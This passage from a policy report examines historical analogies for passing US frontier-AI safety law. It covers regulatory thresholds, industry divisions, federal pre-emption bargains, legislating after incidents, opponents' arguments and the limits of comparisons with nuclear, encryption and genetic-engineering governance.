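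A narrow threshold should reduce opposition if the rule costs the companies it binds little or if some of them would gain from it, but it would do little to prevent opposition to a rule that threatens all of them. A narrow rule puts the whole cost on a few companies, which can organize easily because free-riding is less of a problem in a small group. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a narrower base of opposition has more at stake per member. Chemical makers and DNA suppliers were also few, but they did not fight rules they could live with.

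People outside the threshold must also believe that it will not reach them. California's 2024 bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, yet more than 140 start-ups signed a letter against it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, points to a flaw in the bill's thresholds. Officials could have changed the computing threshold of 10^26 operations from 2027, but could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold as computing became cheaper. By early 2025 Anthropic had reportedly trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. A slightly larger model would have exceeded the computing threshold but escaped the law because it cost less than $100 million to train.

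A revenue threshold, like the $500 million in the June draft, avoids this problem and is easy to check. But it would miss a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model and isn't selling anything yet. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommend that officials be able to change what is measured as well as the number. This would make the law last longer, but it might also revive the start-ups' fear that the law will later cover them.

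### Using differences between companies

A rule is easier to pass if it appeals to the companies that would lose least from it, as the 2009 tobacco law did to Philip Morris. Frontier developers are already divided, so sponsors could get one of them to testify for a bill that its rivals oppose.

A company that supports a safety rule may shape it to suit itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects evidence on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in 2018. One study found that the law cut technology companies' profits by about 2.1 per cent and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden. Another found that websites moved towards large suppliers, which could better afford to comply, and that this made the market more concentrated. Neither study measured the gain in privacy, so neither shows whether the law was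 worthwhile. Because the law applied to small firms as well as large ones, this evidence counts more against broad rules than against rules that exempt small companies.

Suspicion of capture can also damage the company offering support. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded developer, was on the defensive after its draft bill leaked in October 2026. Legislators can reduce the risk by using a company's technical knowledge while leaving the thresholds and the choice of evaluators to people it does not pay. They can also ask what the rule would cost the company endorsing it. If it would cost nothing, the endorsement may be a hedge against a stricter rule.

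A company's good intentions are no substitute for a legal duty. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many businesses joined, but according to a 2020 inspector general's report, few had shared anything useful.

### Trading pre-emption for a federal standard

AI companies want a single national rule, and they might accept stricter requirements to get one. Food companies made a similar bargain over genetically modified ingredients in 2016.

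Congress began to negotiate such a trade in 2026. The June draft combined audits and published safety frameworks with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

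The sponsors then made concessions. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes the bill, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. It generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Trahan's revised version, out by early December, does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not joined it, although the two are still talking. He may have other reasons, but the sequence fits the idea that Republican support depended on pre-emption.

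Pre-emption can be a bad bargain if the federal standard is weak, as the cigarette warning of 1965 was. A time limit on pre-emption may not help much, because Congress can keep extending it, as it has with the bar on passenger safety rules for spaceflight.

If Congress combined the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay with a three-year bar on state laws, most of the federal protections would be missing for half of those three years. Congress could avoid this by overriding state rules only on subjects the federal law covers, and only once the federal rules are in force. Companies would get less certainty from this version, so they would presumably concede less in return.

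### Legislating soon after an incident

A frightening event can overcome the advantage of the existing policy. The discovery of the ozone hole revived the threat of American limits on CFCs after years of inaction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a similar opportunity at the end of the Second World War. For a few years, governments seriously discussed handing control of atomic technology to an international body. The plans failed as the Cold War set in.

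In the summer of 2026, alarm about AI created an opening for legislation. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. By early December Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI, so alarm alone was not enough to produce one.

Laws written in a hurry can also be bad. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after a series of deadly boiler explosions. It required inspections but set no real standard for them, and boilers went on exploding. Congress had to rewrite the law in 1852 and again in 1871. *Boiler Wrecks* argues that the early steamboat laws failed to prevent harm, and concludes that such rules work only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. The 2004 smallpox law that alarmed DNA suppliers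 is a more recent example of poor drafting.

Waiting has its own risks. *The Closing Window* argues that AI companies will probably gain political and economic power, and will use it to resist restraint. *Law Proofing the Future* makes the opposite case, that regulators need detailed knowledge of an industry, which quickly goes out of date. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest doing the slow work before the next incident. Legislators could have a tested bill ready, keep technical details out of the statute so that officials can revise them, and set a date on which the law ends unless Congress renews it, as in Burke Zimmerman's recombinant DNA bill of 1978.

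### The opponents' reading of history

Opponents of AI rules also draw on history, emphasizing the harm that caution has done. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer recall two 2017 bills that would have set federal standards for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers objected, and the bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer argue that driverless cars are far safer than human drivers and would have saved many lives if they had arrived sooner. They also believe overregulation and lawsuits held back nuclear power just as it was becoming cheap.

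Opponents' other main argument is that rules protect established companies. Critics of the 2024 California bill also made this argument, and evidence from European privacy law gives it some support. The history of genetic engineering helps the opponents' case too, because early fears about recombinant DNA and the safety of modified food proved greatly exaggerated.

The driverless car example is weaker than it looks. The 278,000 figure is the total number of deaths, and Frazier and Thierer concede that they can't blame all of them on the bills' opponents. No federal law banned driverless cars in those years, and companies tested them in several states. The technology was also less developed in 2017 than it is now.

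Too little caution has also caused harm. Cigarettes killed far more people than the industry admitted, CFCs damaged the ozone layer sooner than most forecasts suggested, and FTX's customers lost billions while regulators and companies argued about which law applied. Counting famous cases can't show whether too much or too little caution is the more likely mistake with AI.

In the genetic engineering cases, excessive caution did much less harm where officials could easily reverse it. NIH eased its recombinant DNA guidelines within three years, because it could change them itself. The European Union took more than three decades to agree to relax its rules on modified crops, and then only for gene-edited plants. An AI law that officials can loosen would answer part of the opponents' complaint, but its supporters would have to accept that an administration friendly to the opponents might loosen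 it too soon.

### How far the comparisons reach

No earlier technology is a close match for AI. Vermeer compared four that people often mention as models for governing it.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
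| Physical parts to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI could resemble any of these technologies, depending on how it develops. If it proves very dangerous and still needs scarce, expensive equipment, Vermeer thinks something like nuclear oversight could work. If the risks are small, industry standards like the internet's would be enough. If dangerous models become cheap to build, Vermeer recommends shared norms among researchers, as in genetic engineering, and warns against copying the American controls on encryption. Those controls slowed the spread of strong encryption but did not keep it from determined users. They also cost American software firms business and left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

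Most of the cases in this report concern a single product or activity, such as cigarettes or a weapon, but a general-purpose AI model has many uses. A rule on the model could affect hospitals, schools and software firms at once. Its potential opponents therefore outnumber the handful of developers it binds, even if most of those opponents have not noticed the rule yet.

AI also changes faster than any of the industries in the historical cases. American oil companies took about five years to move from opposing methane limits to broadly accepting them. OpenAI went from asking for licences in 2023 to seeking relief from state laws in 2025 and supporting Senate talks in 2026. A score for AI in December 2026 may be out of date within a year. Hatz similarly notes that the most relevant period for the nuclear comparison may shift faster than scholars can study it.

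Publishing a model's weights has no good parallel in the cases. Inspectors can return to a chemical plant, and a government can order a factory to stop making CFCs, but nobody can recall published weights, so a rule has to apply before release. Such a rule is more likely to delay or block a release, which makes it a heavier burden on developers who publish their models.

Rivalry between the United States and China gives opponents an argument that most earlier industries lacked. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies have presented their work as vital to national security. Even Anthropic's leaders have argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. DuPont dealt with foreign rivals by supporting a treaty that bound them too, but an AI treaty would be harder to enforce because inspectors can't easily monitor software. Some researchers Hatz reviews think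 governments could instead track specialized AI chips, much as they track nuclear material.

The nuclear precedent also suggests that a treaty has to look fair to the country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials could make the same objection to a limit on AI that took effect while American companies were ahead.
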